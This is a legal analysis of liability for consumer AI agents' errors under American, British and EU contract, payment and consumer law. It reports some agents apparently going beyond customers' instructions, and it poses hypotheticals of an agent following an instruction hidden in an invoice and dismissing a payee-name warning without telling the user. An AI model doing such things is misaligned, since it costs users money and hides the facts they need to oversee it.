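Software cannot be a legal agent, but the company behind it can. *Mobley v. Workday*, a discrimination case in California, shows how a court might reach that conclusion. Derek Mobley, a Black man over forty with a disability, applied for more than a hundred jobs at companies that used Workday's software to screen applicants. According to *Algorithm as Agent* (Chang, 2026), every application failed, often within minutes. In February 2023 Mobley sued Workday rather than the employers.

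American discrimination law covers an employer's agents as well as the employer. Seyfarth's *Mobley v. Workday* (2024) reports that in July 2024 the court rejected the argument that Workday was an "employment agency" but allowed the claim that it was the employers' agent. Akin Gump's *Court Allows Discrimination Claims Against AI Hiring Tool to Proceed* (2026) explains that employers had traditionally decided which candidates to reject or advance, and had plausibly delegated that job to Workday.

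The case is still some way from a verdict. In May 2025 the court allowed the age claims to proceed on behalf of applicants nationwide. It has since approved notice to the class and ordered Workday to produce its customer list, according to Smith, Gambrell & Russell's *AI Hiring Tools Under Fire*. Its June 2026 ruling on Workday's motion to dismiss was not a final decision on the merits, as lawyers at Duane Morris noted.

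A consumer could make the same argument, because shoppers traditionally choose their own flights and someone who uses an AI agent delegates that choice to the provider's service. If a court accepted that the provider was the user's legal agent, the provider would owe the user duties of care and obedience, and booking a flight in July instead of June would look like a breach of both. The airline could also claim against the provider, which would have money to pay, if it could not hold the user to the ticket.

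But *Mobley* supports this only modestly. It concerns statutes that expressly mention agents, and the court was deciding whether the claim could proceed, not whether Workday was liable. It also concerns whether a vendor can be liable to the people it screens out, while case A concerns whether a vendor can bind its own customer to a contract. A provider can also state in its terms that it does not act as the user's legal agent, although courts consider how the parties actually deal with each other as well as the wording of the terms.

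### When the site does not want agents

A user can give an AI agent permission to shop, but the store may object. In November 2025, Amazon sued the AI company Perplexity over the assistant in its Comet browser, which can search and buy on Amazon through the user's account. Amazon had told Perplexity before the launch that it would not allow this, and Perplexity declined to label the assistant's traffic, which would have let Amazon block it.

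Amazon relied mostly on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking. In March 2026 a district court granted Amazon a preliminary injunction, a temporary ban while the case continues. It reasoned that the assistant had the user's permission but not Amazon's. An earlier case, in which Facebook stopped another company from using Facebook members' accounts, supported that view.

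The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, lifted the ban on August 4, 2026. The statute punishes "whoever" accesses a computer without authorization, and the judges held that the assistant is "a tool, not a person". Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026) explains that the assistant's design was decisive. The assistant sends screenshots to Perplexity's servers, which return instructions, but only the user's browser communicates with Amazon, so the user was accessing Amazon rather than Perplexity doing so. The result might be different for an agent that contacts the shop directly from its provider's servers.

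The judges also worried that Amazon's reading could expose ordinary users to criminal liability. They stressed that they were not setting general rules for AI agents, and they left open whether Perplexity could be liable for the assistant's acts in other contexts, including tort claims. A provider therefore cannot cite the case as proof that it is not liable to a consumer who loses money.

The ruling has a downside for users, because if they are the ones accessing the site, they may also be the ones breaking its rules. The court noted that Amazon could still regulate access through its terms of service. In comments published with McCarthy (2026), *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, the law professor Eric Goldman asks where this leaves Perplexity's users. He also expects courts to look more closely at how much a provider does, since at some undefined point the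 provider could become the one who acts.

On August 18, Amazon asked the full court to rehear the case, FindLaw reported. The court left the ruling in place on September 10, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). Amazon then filed an amended complaint that accuses Perplexity of misleading the appeals court. It also blocked Muse, Meta's AI assistant, on the ground that unauthorized agents breach terms Amazon's customers have accepted. Constantin (2026), in *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*, notes that both moves rely on contract law rather than hacking law.

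A shop's ban on agents does not by itself cancel a purchase the shop has accepted. The ban may give the shop grounds to refuse an order or close the user's account, and it weakens the user's position in a dispute. Amazon complains that Muse does not identify itself while browsing. If a seller cannot tell an agent from its user, it has even less reason to suspect that software made a mistake.

### Applying the rules to case A

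Suppose the user asked for a June flight and the agent bought a July one. In the original version of case A, the user approved a screen that showed the July date. In a second version, the user had told the agent to buy without asking for approval. A judge or complaints handler could work through both versions as follows.

1. **Did the user authorize this ticket?** With the screen, yes. The user approved a specific ticket, and that approval overrides the earlier request for June. Without it, the agent had permission to buy a flight but not this one, so actual authority is missing.
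2. **Can the airline hold the user to it anyway?** With the screen, the airline hardly needs another argument. Without it, the airline can rely on the tool view, under which the order is the user's own act and section 14 of UETA makes the contract valid. It can also argue apparent authority, since the user supplied the name, the card and perhaps the login.
3. **Does section 10 let the user out?** With the screen, almost certainly not, because the user had a clear chance to correct the date. Without it, the user would have to persuade a court that the agent's error counts as the user's own and that the airline's system offered no chance to fix it. The airline's review page would probably defeat that argument.
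4. **Should the airline have known?** In both versions the order looked normal. The answer changes if the airline could see signed conditions that required June, or if the same order contained a note about a wedding on June 12.
5. **Has the user accepted the ticket since?** A user who learns of the error should tell the airline at once and should not use the ticket. Delay makes it easier for the airline to argue that the user ratified the purchase.

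If the agent showed the user a screen with the date before buying the $1,400 ticket, the purchase very likely binds the user. The user is probably bound even without that screen, but this is less certain because no American court has yet ruled clearly on a consumer in this position. The missing screen may matter more in a claim against the provider, which decided whether its agent would show the date before buying.

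## Finding out whether the payment can be reversed

A user who has to honor a purchase may still get the money back from a bank or card issuer, because payment law has separate tests for who started the payment, whether the user allowed it and how quickly the user complained. Getting the money back does not cancel the debt. If the card issuer reverses the $1,400 payment in case A while the ticket contract stands, the airline can still demand the fare. Reversal matters most in case C, where $4,000 went to a stranger to whom the user owed nothing.

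### What counts as unauthorized in American law

The Electronic Fund Transfer Act of 1978 covers most electronic payments from a consumer's bank account, including debit card purchases and online bill payments, though not most wire transfers. Regulation E contains the detailed rules. A transfer is unauthorized if someone other than the consumer started it without actual authority and the consumer got no benefit from it. If the consumer and the bank disagree about whether a transfer was authorized, the bank has to prove that it was.

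When someone uses a lost or stolen card or password, the consumer's share of the loss depends on when the consumer reports it:

- The consumer pays at most $50 after reporting within two business days of learning of the loss or theft.
- The limit rises to $500 if the consumer misses that deadline.
- If the consumer also fails to report an unauthorized transfer within 60 days of the bank sending the statement that shows it, there is no limit on later transfers that a timely report would have prevented.

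A consumer's carelessness does not raise these limits. Under the regulation's official commentary, they apply even to a consumer who wrote a PIN on the card. A bank therefore cannot charge the user more for an unauthorized transfer by arguing that the user should have watched the agent more closely.

One exception creates a difficulty for users of AI agents. A transfer is not unauthorized if the consumer "furnished" the card, code or other means of access to the person who made it. If a consumer lends a nephew a debit card to withdraw $100 and he withdraws $900, the consumer bears the whole $900. The exception ends when the consumer tells the bank that the nephew no longer has permission, and the bank bears any withdrawals he makes after that.

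The Consumer Bankers Association treats this exception as the main uncertainty about agents' payments. Its white paper gets one detail wrong. A transfer that benefits the consumer is not unauthorized in the first place, but the paper suggests that the benefit stops the exception from applying.

### Whether an AI agent is a "person"

Regulation E defines a person as a human being or an organization, and software is neither. A user who gave their password to a program might therefore argue that the exception does not apply.

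This argument does not help the consumer, because the main definition also uses the word "person". A transfer is unauthorized only if a person other than the consumer started it. If the program is not a person and nobody else was involved, the payment looks like the consumer's own, and the consumer loses the protection even though the exception does not apply.

The user could instead argue that the provider made the payment, since an organization counts as a person. The provider had no authority to pay a stranger, and the user got nothing from the payment, so it fits the main definition. But the exception covers people to whom the user gave access to the account, and the user gave the provider that access. On either reading, the user in case C probably bears the $4,000 loss.

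The result is better for the user if a criminal steals the login from the provider and uses it. The user never gave the criminal access, so the $50 and $500 limits should apply. The case is harder if a criminal hides an instruction in an invoice, and the agent follows it and sends the money using the access the user gave it. The bank can argue that the provider started the transfer, while the user can argue that the criminal started it through the agent. The wording of the Act does not clearly support either argument.

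Lande (2026) warns in *New Reg E Liability* that agents could also dramatically increase what banks owe under the Act. This could happen even if users bear the cost of most agent errors, because the bank has the burden of proof and may see only a login from an unfamiliar device. If the customer denies having given an agent access, the bank has to investigate, normally within ten business days, or within 45 days if it provisionally returns the money.

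Regulation E can also apply to the provider, because it covers non-banks that issue a means of access to a consumer's account and agree to provide transfer services. A provider that only fills in the user's existing card number is probably not covered, but one that issues its own payment credential might owe the user the same investigation a bank would.

### What the banks changed in late 2026

On October 13, JPMorgan's chief executive, Jamie Dimon, said the bank was blocking outside AI agents from logging in to customers' accounts or acting on them. Hong (2026) reports in *‘You don’t want rogue agents’* that he cited security risks. Nine days later, Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop* that unvetted agents were already getting into accounts at American banks. Some had apparently gone beyond their customers' instructions, although Reuters could not immediately verify this, according to EconoTimes'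 *JPMorgan Blocks Some Credential-Sharing Services That Let AI Agents Move Money* (2026).

Other banks followed in November. PNC restricted unauthorized transfers and payments by AI, and Bank of America warned customers not to give AI systems their login details, according to The Korea Daily's *AI Banking Liability* (2026). Citi revised its online terms to treat whatever an outside agent does as the customer's own act, which makes the customer responsible even if someone hacks the agent, according to 송's Korean news report *씨티은행, AI 에이전트가 해킹당해도 고객 책임…JP모건·PNC 이어 약관 고쳤다* (2026).

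Wells Fargo's new terms took effect on November 24. In its summary, *We Are Updating Our Online Access Agreement* (2026), the bank warns that it may treat requests sent through a third-party AI tool "as if they came directly from you". Customers have to manage the tool's access, and the bank may block tools it does not want. *Wells Fargo's New Rule* (Faisal, 2026) quotes stronger wording from the agreement's new Section 15, under which an agent's instructions are "deemed to have been initiated and authorized directly by you, without further verification".

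Wells Fargo already had a similar rule for people whom customers appointed to use their accounts. The previous version of its *Online Access Agreement* (2026), which took effect in May, made customers responsible for every transaction by such a person, including those the customer "did not want or intend". The rule applied "unless prohibited by applicable law", and The Korea Daily reports a similar exception for statutory consumer protections in the new section on AI. The May agreement also sent most disputes to arbitration and barred class actions. If those clauses remain, courts may get few chances to interpret the new section.

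### How far these terms can go

A consumer cannot waive rights under the Electronic Fund Transfer Act in an agreement with anyone, although a bank can offer more protection than the Act requires. Under the official commentary to Regulation E, a bank also cannot raise the limits on a consumer's liability by contract.

So a judge or complaints handler should apply the Act first and look at the bank's terms afterwards. The terms then have different effects in three situations:

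- **The agent made a mistake using a login the user gave it.** The exception probably leaves the loss with the user anyway, so the terms take nothing away.
- **The user had already told the bank to stop the agent.** Any later transfer is unauthorized under the Act, and the bank cannot use its terms to charge the user for it.
- **A criminal stole the login.** The Act's limits should apply. A term that makes the customer bear the whole loss after a hack is probably unenforceable to that extent.

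A bank may argue that its terms waive nothing and merely define the payment as authorized. That argument should fail, because the Act's test is whether the person who made the transfer had *actual* authority. If a bank could meet that test by declaring every transfer authorized in advance, the ban on waivers would have no effect.

The banks can reasonably argue that, like the airline in case A, they cannot see what the customer told the agent. They also have security concerns. *Banks warn AI shopping agents could increase risk of scams, fraud* (Revell, 2026) reports that a coalition of global banks has warned that shopping agents could expose card details and weaken payment security. But the banks also have a commercial interest. *Bankerna* (Colliander, 2026) points out that several of them tightened their terms while building their own AI assistants.

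PNC's chief executive, Bill Demchak, wants AI developers to bear responsibility for transaction accidents, The Korea Daily reports. His argument is strongest when an agent misreads an invoice, because the provider can test for such errors and the bank cannot. But it does not help a user who needs the money now, because the new terms give customers no claim against an AI company.

Consumer advocates such as the National Consumer Law Center have argued since well before these terms that the Act should also protect people who send money to the wrong person by mistake. That change would help users in case C more than any ruling on the banks' new terms, because the main obstacle there is the Act itself.

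Regulators have started to examine bank terms that make customers bear losses caused by AI agents. PYMNTS's *Regulators Take Closer Look at Banks’ Agentic AI Policies* (2026) reported on December 7 that regulators were looking at whether banks were unfairly trying to hold customers liable. A day later, PYMNTS's *California Scrutinizes Bank Terms That Put AI Agent Losses on Customers* (2026) reported that the state was examining major banks. California launched a consumer agency in July under Rohit Chopra, a former director of the federal Consumer Financial Protection Bureau. In August he announced that the agency would investigate how businesses use AI, according to Orrick's *Chopra says new California consumer protection agency will investigate AI* (2026).

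In 2024, the CFPB warned that including an unenforceable term in a consumer contract can be deceptive, because customers who read it may give up a valid claim. The CFPB withdrew that guidance in 2025, but a state could make the same argument under its own law. A term that covers hacked agents would be an obvious target. Federal action looks less likely, because the banking agencies spent 2026 excluding agentic AI from their guidance (Pape, 2026, *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system*).

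### Credit cards, chargebacks and stablecoins

Credit cards fall under a different law, the Truth in Lending Act, and its Regulation Z. A cardholder pays at most $50 for unauthorized use, and the card issuer has to prove authorization. But use is unauthorized only if the person using the card had no "actual, implied, or apparent authority". A user who gives an agent a card has probably given it at least apparent authority, and under the official commentary the cardholder is liable when someone they authorized exceeds that authority. A credit card therefore protects the user hardly better than a debit card when an agent does more than it was authorized to do.

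The main advantage of a credit card is the right to dispute a billing error, which includes a charge for goods or services that the seller did not deliver as agreed. This right applies no matter who authorized the charge. The cardholder has 60 days from the first statement showing the charge to write to the issuer, and can withhold the disputed amount while the issuer investigates. A consumer who used a debit card or bank transfer cannot withhold payment, because the money has already left the account.

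Card networks such as Visa and Mastercard also require issuers to waive even the $50 for unauthorized use, subject to conditions. They let issuers reclaim a payment from the seller's bank, which is called a chargeback. These rules, which also cover debit cards, help when a seller fails to deliver, but not when the agent ordered the wrong thing. In case A, the airline can produce the order for July and a valid July ticket, so a chargeback would probably fail.

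The Consumer Bankers Association worries that agents will move payments off the card networks to avoid the fees sellers pay. One alternative is the stablecoin, a digital token that its issuer promises to keep at a fixed value, usually one dollar. A stablecoin transfer has no built-in chargeback, and the user usually cannot reverse it without the recipient's cooperation. It is also unclear whether Regulation E applies. The CFPB proposed extending the regulation to such payments in January 2025, then withdrew the proposal in May.

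An agent that chooses how to pay also chooses how much protection the user has. A user might save $80 (2%) on a $4,000 payment and lose the right to dispute the other $3,920. Few users would notice, because the receipt would show only a lower price. A provider could prevent this by requiring approval before its agent uses a less protected method.

### What a signed payment mandate proves

A bank that has to prove authorization can produce a payment mandate, such as AP2's, that records the limits the user signed. The mandate makes it harder for users to deny payments they allowed and easier for them to show that a payment went beyond the limits.

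In case C, how much the mandate helps depends on the conditions the user or the agent wrote into it. Suppose the user signed a mandate to pay invoices from a named plumber up to $5,000. If the mandate does not include the plumber's account number, the agent can read the wrong number off the invoice and the $4,000 payment will still pass. If it does, the company that checks the conditions can refuse the payment before the money leaves.

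A mandate does not show whether the agent chose well within the limits the user signed. The signature may make the user's case look weaker than it is, because a complaints handler could mistake consent to a range of purchases for approval of a particular one.

Proof that the agent broke the limits also does not guarantee a refund under Regulation E, because the exception for furnished access covers someone who has the user's permission and then exceeds it. The user would have a better argument if the bank had received the mandate before the payment. The user could then say the bank had notice that anything outside the limits was unauthorized. But the exception refers to notice that transfers are "no longer" authorized, and it is not clear that a limit set at the start would count.

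### Consent and refunds in the UK

Under the UK's Payment Services Regulations 2017, a payment is authorized only if the payer consented to it in the form and by the procedure agreed with the bank. The bank must normally refund an unauthorized payment by the end of the next business day. The customer may have to pay up to £35 of the loss if someone used a lost, stolen or misappropriated card or login.

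Banks must also authenticate most online payments by checking two separate things, such as a password and a phone. If the bank skips a required check, the customer generally bears none of the loss from an unauthorized payment unless they acted fraudulently. A successful check helps the bank's case, but under the regulations a record of it is not necessarily enough to prove consent. This matters when an agent can read the codes sent to the customer's phone, because the check then shows only that the agent had access to the phone.

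A customer loses the £35 limit if, through gross negligence, they fail to keep login details safe or follow the bank's reasonable terms. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) interprets gross negligence as a very significant degree of carelessness. Giving a password to an unknown program after a clear warning might qualify, but using a well-known agent as its provider recommends is much less likely to.

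The UK also licenses firms to start payments from customers' bank accounts with their consent, without taking over their passwords. If such a payment is unauthorized, the bank refunds the customer first and can then recover the money from the firm if the firm was responsible. An AI provider with this license would pay for some of its own failures, as Demchak wants, and the user would not have to wait while the bank and the provider argued. But the refund rule does not apply if the user consented to the payment and the agent merely made a poor choice.

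A further rule applies in Case C. A bank that sends money to the account number in the payment order has carried out the order correctly, even if the number is wrong. It must make reasonable efforts to recover the money. If it fails, it must give the customer, on written request, any information it has that would help with a claim against the recipient. A user who told the agent to pay bills as they arrive would therefore probably bear the loss. They could argue that they never consented to pay a stranger, but the bank would reply that they consented to the procedure and that the agent supplied the wrong number.

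A name check might prevent the mistake. Most British banks compare the name the payer enters with the name on the receiving account and warn of a mismatch. In case C, the supplier's name would not match the name on the stranger's account. But the warning would go to whoever was making the payment, which might be the agent. If the agent dismissed the warning without telling the user, that would be strong evidence against the provider.

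Since October 2024, British banks have also had to refund many customers whom fraudsters trick into sending money from one UK account to another. The maximum refund is £85,000 per claim, split equally between the sending and receiving banks. The sending bank can deduct up to £100, and it can refuse a customer who was grossly negligent, unless the customer was vulnerable. The scheme does not help in case C because nobody deceived the user. If a fake invoice had fooled only the agent, the bank could argue that the fraudster had not deceived the consumer. The better view is that the scheme should still apply, since the fraudster obtained the user's money by the same lie, but the rules were written with human victims in mind.

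Outside that scheme, British courts give banks little responsibility for judging a customer's payments. In *Philipp v Barclays* (2023), the Supreme Court held that a bank must normally carry out a customer's clear instruction, even when a fraudster has tricked the customer into giving it. But the court said that when the instruction comes from the customer's legal agent, and the bank has reason to suspect that the agent lacks authority, it must check with the customer. A user could argue that banks should do the same for AI agents, but would still have to show that the bank had reason to be suspicious, and an ordinary bill for $4,000 probably would not give it one.

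NatWest, Lloyds and Starling were working with the FCA on trials of their own AI agents for retail customers, according to Reuters' *Agentic AI race by British banks raises new risks for regulator* (2025). CeFPro Connect reports that the FCA plans to apply its existing rules, including the Consumer Duty. That duty requires financial firms to act to deliver good outcomes for retail customers, so a complaints handler has a reason to ask why a bank's own agent ignored a mismatched name, even if the payment was technically authorized.

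### The EU's unfinished reform

The EU's current law, the second Payment Services Directive, is similar to the British regulations, which originally implemented it. A customer usually loses at most €50 to unauthorized payments. Since October 2025, banks in the euro area have had to check whether the payee's name matches the account number before a transfer. A bank that fails to offer this check may have to refund a payment that goes to the wrong account as a result.

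The European Parliament and the member states reached a provisional deal on a replacement in November 2025. It would require banks to refund customers tricked by a fraudster posing as the bank. Online platforms that fail to remove fraudulent content after learning of it could have to reimburse the banks. The new rules have a transition period, so the current directive still governs payments made in late 2026. Even under the new rules, if an agent sends a payment to the wrong account and no fraud is involved, a refund would depend mainly on consent and the name check.

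### What the user loses in case C

The table shows the likely loss from the $4,000 payment, assuming the user reports it promptly and the bank cannot recover the money from the stranger. The first column of results is case C, and the other two are variations on it.

| How the agent paid | The agent misread the invoice | The user had already told the bank to stop the agent | A thief used a stolen login or card |
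|---|---|---|---|
| US transfer from a bank account | $4,000 | $0 | Up to $50 |
| US credit card | $0 if the stranger supplied nothing, otherwise probably $4,000 | $0 | Up to $50 by law, usually $0 under network rules |
| UK bank transfer | The full $4,000 equivalent | £0 | Up to £35, unless the user was grossly negligent |

A credit card payment has to go to a business that accepts cards, and the user's chance of reversing a mistaken one depends on whether that business can show it delivered what was ordered. If the agent paid the wrong plumber, who did no work for the user, the user can dispute the charge for services not delivered. If the agent used the wrong customer number and paid a neighbor's electricity bill, the electricity company can show that it credited the account named in the order. The user would then have to argue that the payment was unauthorized, and would probably lose.

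A user who has no right to a refund may still recover the money by acting quickly. Payments between American bank accounts often go through a network called ACH, whose rules allow the sender's side to attempt a reversal within five banking days if the money went to the wrong recipient. The attempt can fail if the recipient has emptied the account. Instant payments are harder to recover because the recipient can spend the money within seconds.

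The user can also claim the money from the stranger, since someone who receives a payment by mistake generally has to return it. That claim is worth little if the stranger has disappeared or has no money. The user should therefore call the bank as soon as they notice the error, ask it to recall the payment, and revoke the agent's access in the same call. Revoking access will make the bank responsible for the agent's next payment, though it will not undo the first $4,000 payment.

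## Holding the provider to its promises and testing its disclaimers

Case B involves no payment that a bank could reverse, because the $6,000 is a refund the user never received. The user's only realistic claim is against the provider whose agent prepared the return. That claim depends on what the provider promised about the agent and whether its terms of service can validly disclaim those promises.

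### Air Canada's chatbot

The Civil Resolution Tribunal, which decides small claims in British Columbia, issued the best-known ruling on a company's responsibility for what its AI tells consumers, *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024). The sums below are in Canadian dollars.

Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario on November 11, 2022. That day Moffatt visited Air Canada's website to book a flight from Vancouver to Toronto and asked its chatbot about bereavement fares, which are cheaper tickets for people traveling because of a death in the family. According to the chatbot, customers who had already traveled could apply for the lower fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue. But the answer also linked to a page stating that the airline gave no bereavement discount after the trip. Moffatt bought a ticket to Toronto for $794.98 and, five days later, a ticket home for $845.38. An employee had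 told Moffatt by phone to expect a bereavement fare of about $380 each way.

Moffatt applied for the difference on November 17 and exchanged emails with the airline for months. In February 2023 an Air Canada representative admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words", but the two sides could not agree on a refund.

Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Christopher Rivers, who decided the case, took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". He found that the chatbot was part of Air Canada's website and that the airline was responsible for everything on the site. Air Canada also pointed out that Moffatt could have found the correct rule on another page of the site. Rivers answered that the airline had not explained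 why customers should have to check one part of its website against another.

Rivers found the airline liable for negligent misrepresentation, which means carelessly giving false information to someone who reasonably relies on it and loses money. Air Canada had to pay $812.02, made up of $650.88 in damages, $36.14 in interest and $125 in tribunal fees. The claim is useful to users of AI agents because few other negligence claims allow recovery of pure economic loss.

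The decision does not bind other courts, and it left disclaimers untested. Air Canada relied on its standard conditions but never gave the tribunal a copy, so Rivers did not have to decide whether those conditions protected the airline.

It is also less clear what happens when the AI works for the consumer. In *Moffatt*, Air Canada's chatbot described the airline's rules to a customer. If a user's own agent misreads those rules, the airline has made no false statement, and *Moffatt* gives the user no claim against the airline.

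Moffatt's case is more helpful against the agent's provider. If a tax agent reports that a return is complete and ready to file, that message appears in the provider's app, just as the chatbot's answer appeared on the airline's website. The user in case B also had less chance to find the mistake than Moffatt, who could have found the right answer with one click. But most providers warn users that their agents make mistakes, so they can argue that relying on the message was unreasonable.

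### Promises nobody tested

A user may have a stronger claim over what the provider's own staff wrote in its advertising. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces federal law against deceptive advertising, brought a case against DoNotPay, an online subscription service, over its advertising.

DoNotPay called its service "the world's first robot lawyer". The Federal Register's *DoNotPay, Inc.; Analysis of Proposed Consent Order To Aid Public Comment* (2024) lists other things it advertised, including "ironclad" demand letters, contracts, small claims court complaints and parking ticket appeals. The FTC alleged that DoNotPay never tested whether the service performed as well as a human lawyer and never hired lawyers to check its legal work.

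DoNotPay settled without admitting or denying the allegations, according to the ABA Journal's *'Robot lawyer' website DoNotPay settles FTC claims it couldn't deliver on promises*. In January 2025, the FTC voted 5–0 to approve the final order, which required the company to pay $193,000 and notify people who had subscribed between 2021 and 2023. The order also bars DoNotPay from advertising that its service performs like a real lawyer unless it has enough evidence.

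The FTC did not need to show that any particular letter or contract was bad, because its long-standing policy requires a company to have a reasonable basis for a factual claim before advertising it. This policy suits tasks that consumers can't check well, since a regulator can ask the company for its test results. People who buy a coat or a restaurant meal can find out for themselves whether the advertising was true. Someone who buys a contract from a robot lawyer may never learn that it is flawed, and has little else to rely on besides the advertisement.

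The order did much less for individual customers. A consumer cannot sue under the FTC Act, and $193,000 would cover little of the losses if many subscribers had lost a court case. Customers who want compensation usually have to rely on state consumer protection law.

Later cases have come closer to AI agents but have not decided a claim like case B. In August 2025 the FTC sued Air AI, which sold software for making sales calls, over its claims about earnings and refunds, but its customers were small businesses. TechRound reports that in 2026 an insurer sued OpenAI in federal court in Illinois over a chat in which ChatGPT accused a user's lawyer of "gaslighting" her about a settlement. The insurer was the user's opponent in that dispute.

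### What providers ask of their users

Providers promise much less in their terms of service than in their advertising. OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026) govern general use, and its *Service terms* (2026), updated on November 13, add rules for agents. Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025) cover answers and actions. Microsoft (2025) has separate terms for its assistant, Copilot. The table compares the American versions.

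| Provider | Checking the output | Responsibility for the agent's actions | Cap on damages |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | "You must evaluate Output for accuracy and appropriateness for your use case" | "You are responsible for actions they take" | The fees for the past 12 months or $100, whichever is greater |
| Anthropic | Users should not rely on output or actions "without independently confirming their accuracy" | The user is responsible for "all Actions" | The fees for the past six months or $100, whichever is greater |
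| Microsoft | "check the information you get from Copilot before you make decisions or act" | "you are solely responsible for those Actions and any results or consequences" | None in the Copilot terms, but Microsoft's general services agreement also applies |

A user who pays $20 a month could therefore recover at most $240 from OpenAI (4% of the loss in case B) or $120 from Anthropic (2%). Anthropic and Microsoft also require consumers to cover claims that other people bring over the consumer's use of the service. OpenAI requires this only of businesses.

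When a purchase goes wrong, the companies direct users elsewhere. OpenAI tells them to monitor their accounts and report errors to the bank or payment provider, although several banks now treat an agent's payments as the customer's own. Microsoft sends complaints about a product to the seller and complaints about the payment to the bank, though neither of them chose the product.

These duties are hard to reconcile with the reason people use agents. In a guide to Copilot for individual users, Microsoft offers help to get "from idea to finished work" and says that its Cowork feature can "deliver completed to-dos". Yet its October 2025 terms describe Copilot as "for entertainment purposes only". ITPro reported that Microsoft planned to change that wording, and noted that other developers also disclaim accuracy but do not call their products entertainment.

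The duty to check that the terms impose is light in case A, since the user only has to read a date. In case B, the user would have to study the tax rules or pay an accountant, which would cancel out the effort the agent saved and leave little reason to use it.

Pandit, Blankvoort and colleagues (2026), in *Terms of (Ab)Use*, found the same pattern across six services, including Google's Gemini, Mistral's Le Chat and DeepSeek. Two people independently coded each service's terms as they stood in November 2025. None of the six companies promised accurate output. All made users responsible for ensuring that output met the company's rules, but none explained how a user could control what the model produced. Much of this responsibility concerns complaints by third parties, such as copyright owners, so it does not automatically settle who pays when the user loses money.

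A more specialized agent may come with better terms. Loyal Agents, a project that compares AI companies' terms, points out that a company building an agent on someone else's model can accept duties that the model's developer refuses. Tax-software companies, for instance, have long guaranteed their calculations. A user should therefore find out which company's terms they accepted.

### American contract law

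A provider's terms generally bind an American user who clicked a button next to a clear notice of them, but individual clauses may still be unenforceable.

American law usually lets a company sell something "as is". Under the Uniform Commercial Code, which governs sales of goods in almost every state, a seller can use conspicuous wording to exclude the promises of quality that the law would otherwise imply. Courts disagree about whether online software counts as goods, but they often enforce similar disclaimers for services.

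A specific promise is harder to disclaim. Suppose a provider advertises that its agent "finds every credit you qualify for". Under the Code, a factual claim that forms part of the bargain is an express warranty, and a general disclaimer that contradicts it has no effect. The provider could argue that the Code does not apply, or that the advertisement never became part of the contract. OpenAI could support the second argument with the clause in its terms that makes them the entire agreement.

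A lawsuit under state consumer protection law can avoid this problem because it concerns deception as well as the contract. California law governs OpenAI's terms. The state's Consumers Legal Remedies Act bars businesses from misrepresenting what their services do, lets consumers seek damages, and voids any waiver of these rights. Courts have disagreed about whether the Act covers software. In *Williams v. Gerber* (2008), which also involved the Act, a federal appeals court held that shoppers need not read the small print on the side of a box to correct a misleading claim on the front. Later courts have let small print explain an ambiguous claim, and they treat vague boasts as ordinary sales talk. "Finished work" is probably too vague to sue over, but "every credit you qualify for" is specific, and one missed credit is enough to make it false.

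The cap on damages is more likely to survive. A court can reject it as unconscionable, but in California the user has to show both an unfair bargaining process and an unfairly one-sided result. Nobody negotiates these terms, which helps show that the process was unfair. California also bars a company from using its terms to escape liability for fraud or deliberate harm, and generally for gross negligence. If the provider was merely careless and the user lost only money, a court may well limit damages to the $100 minimum or the refund of fees.

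OpenAI requires arbitration for most disputes but exempts individual claims in small claims court. In California, those courts hear individuals' claims of up to $12,500, so a $6,000 claim would be within the limit.

### Stronger protection in Britain and Europe

The Consumer Rights Act 2015 gives British consumers rights that a provider cannot exclude, even with an "as is" clause. The provider must supply its service with reasonable care and skill. Its statements to the consumer about the service also become part of the contract if the consumer takes them into account when signing up, unless the provider qualified them at the time.

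Whether the cap binds the user depends on how a court classifies the agent. If it is a service, the provider cannot limit its liability to less than the price the consumer paid, and a higher cap has to pass a fairness test. If it is digital content that the consumer paid for, it must be of satisfactory quality, and the provider cannot limit its liability if it is not. An agent has features of both because it is software that does a job. The digital content rules would suit the user in case B better because they do not require proof of carelessness, but the user would still have to persuade a court that a missed credit made the software unsatisfactory.

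A warning can lower the quality a buyer is entitled to expect from digital content, but only if the provider specifically points out the problem beforehand. "This agent does not check for education credits" would qualify, but "AI can make mistakes" probably would not, because the user would not know what to look for.

The fairness test also applies to the duty to check. A term is unfair if, contrary to good faith, it causes a significant imbalance between the parties to the consumer's detriment. Requiring users to read the date on a flight seems fair, but requiring a layperson to verify a tax return looks unfair, because the provider is selling the agent to people who lack that skill. The provider could argue that the term merely describes what it sells, which is a draft for the user to check. Courts do not assess the fairness of such core terms if those terms are transparent and prominent,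 but a company that advertises finished work will find it hard to meet that condition.

The same fairness test comes from the EU's 1993 directive on unfair contract terms, which lists terms that may be unfair. One entry covers clauses that inappropriately limit a consumer's rights when a service performs badly. Pandit and colleagues think the terms they studied may fall under this and other entries. They are probably right about blanket disclaimers, but a national court would have to judge each clause, and the study did not cover the companies' advertisements.

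The EU's 2019 directive on digital content also covers digital services, so the British classification problem matters less. It includes many services that consumers receive in exchange for personal data instead of money. The service must match its description and perform as consumers can reasonably expect, taking its advertising into account. The provider can depart from that standard only if the consumer separately and expressly accepts a specific shortcoming. If a problem appears during the contract for a continuously supplied service, the provider must prove that the service met the standard.

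The directive's own remedies are a repair, a lower price or an end to the contract, so a user who wants to recover a lost $6,000 tax credit needs to claim damages under national law. The provider's cap on liability will then be subject to the rules on unfair terms.

OpenAI and Anthropic use separate terms for European consumers. Anthropic's version, issued by its Irish company, still makes the user responsible for all of the agent's actions. If it is unclear whether that clause covers only claims by third parties or also claims by the user against Anthropic, European and British courts should choose the reading that favors the consumer. American courts also tend to read unclear terms against the company that wrote them.

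### The UK regulator's guidance

*Complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026), from the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), is the clearest official statement so far of what businesses owe consumers when they use agents. In this guidance, published on March 9, the CMA tells businesses that they are responsible for an AI agent in the same way as for an employee, even if another company designed or supplied the agent. The CMA enforces consumer law and can fine a business up to 10% of its worldwide turnover for breaking it. The business may also have to compensate customers.

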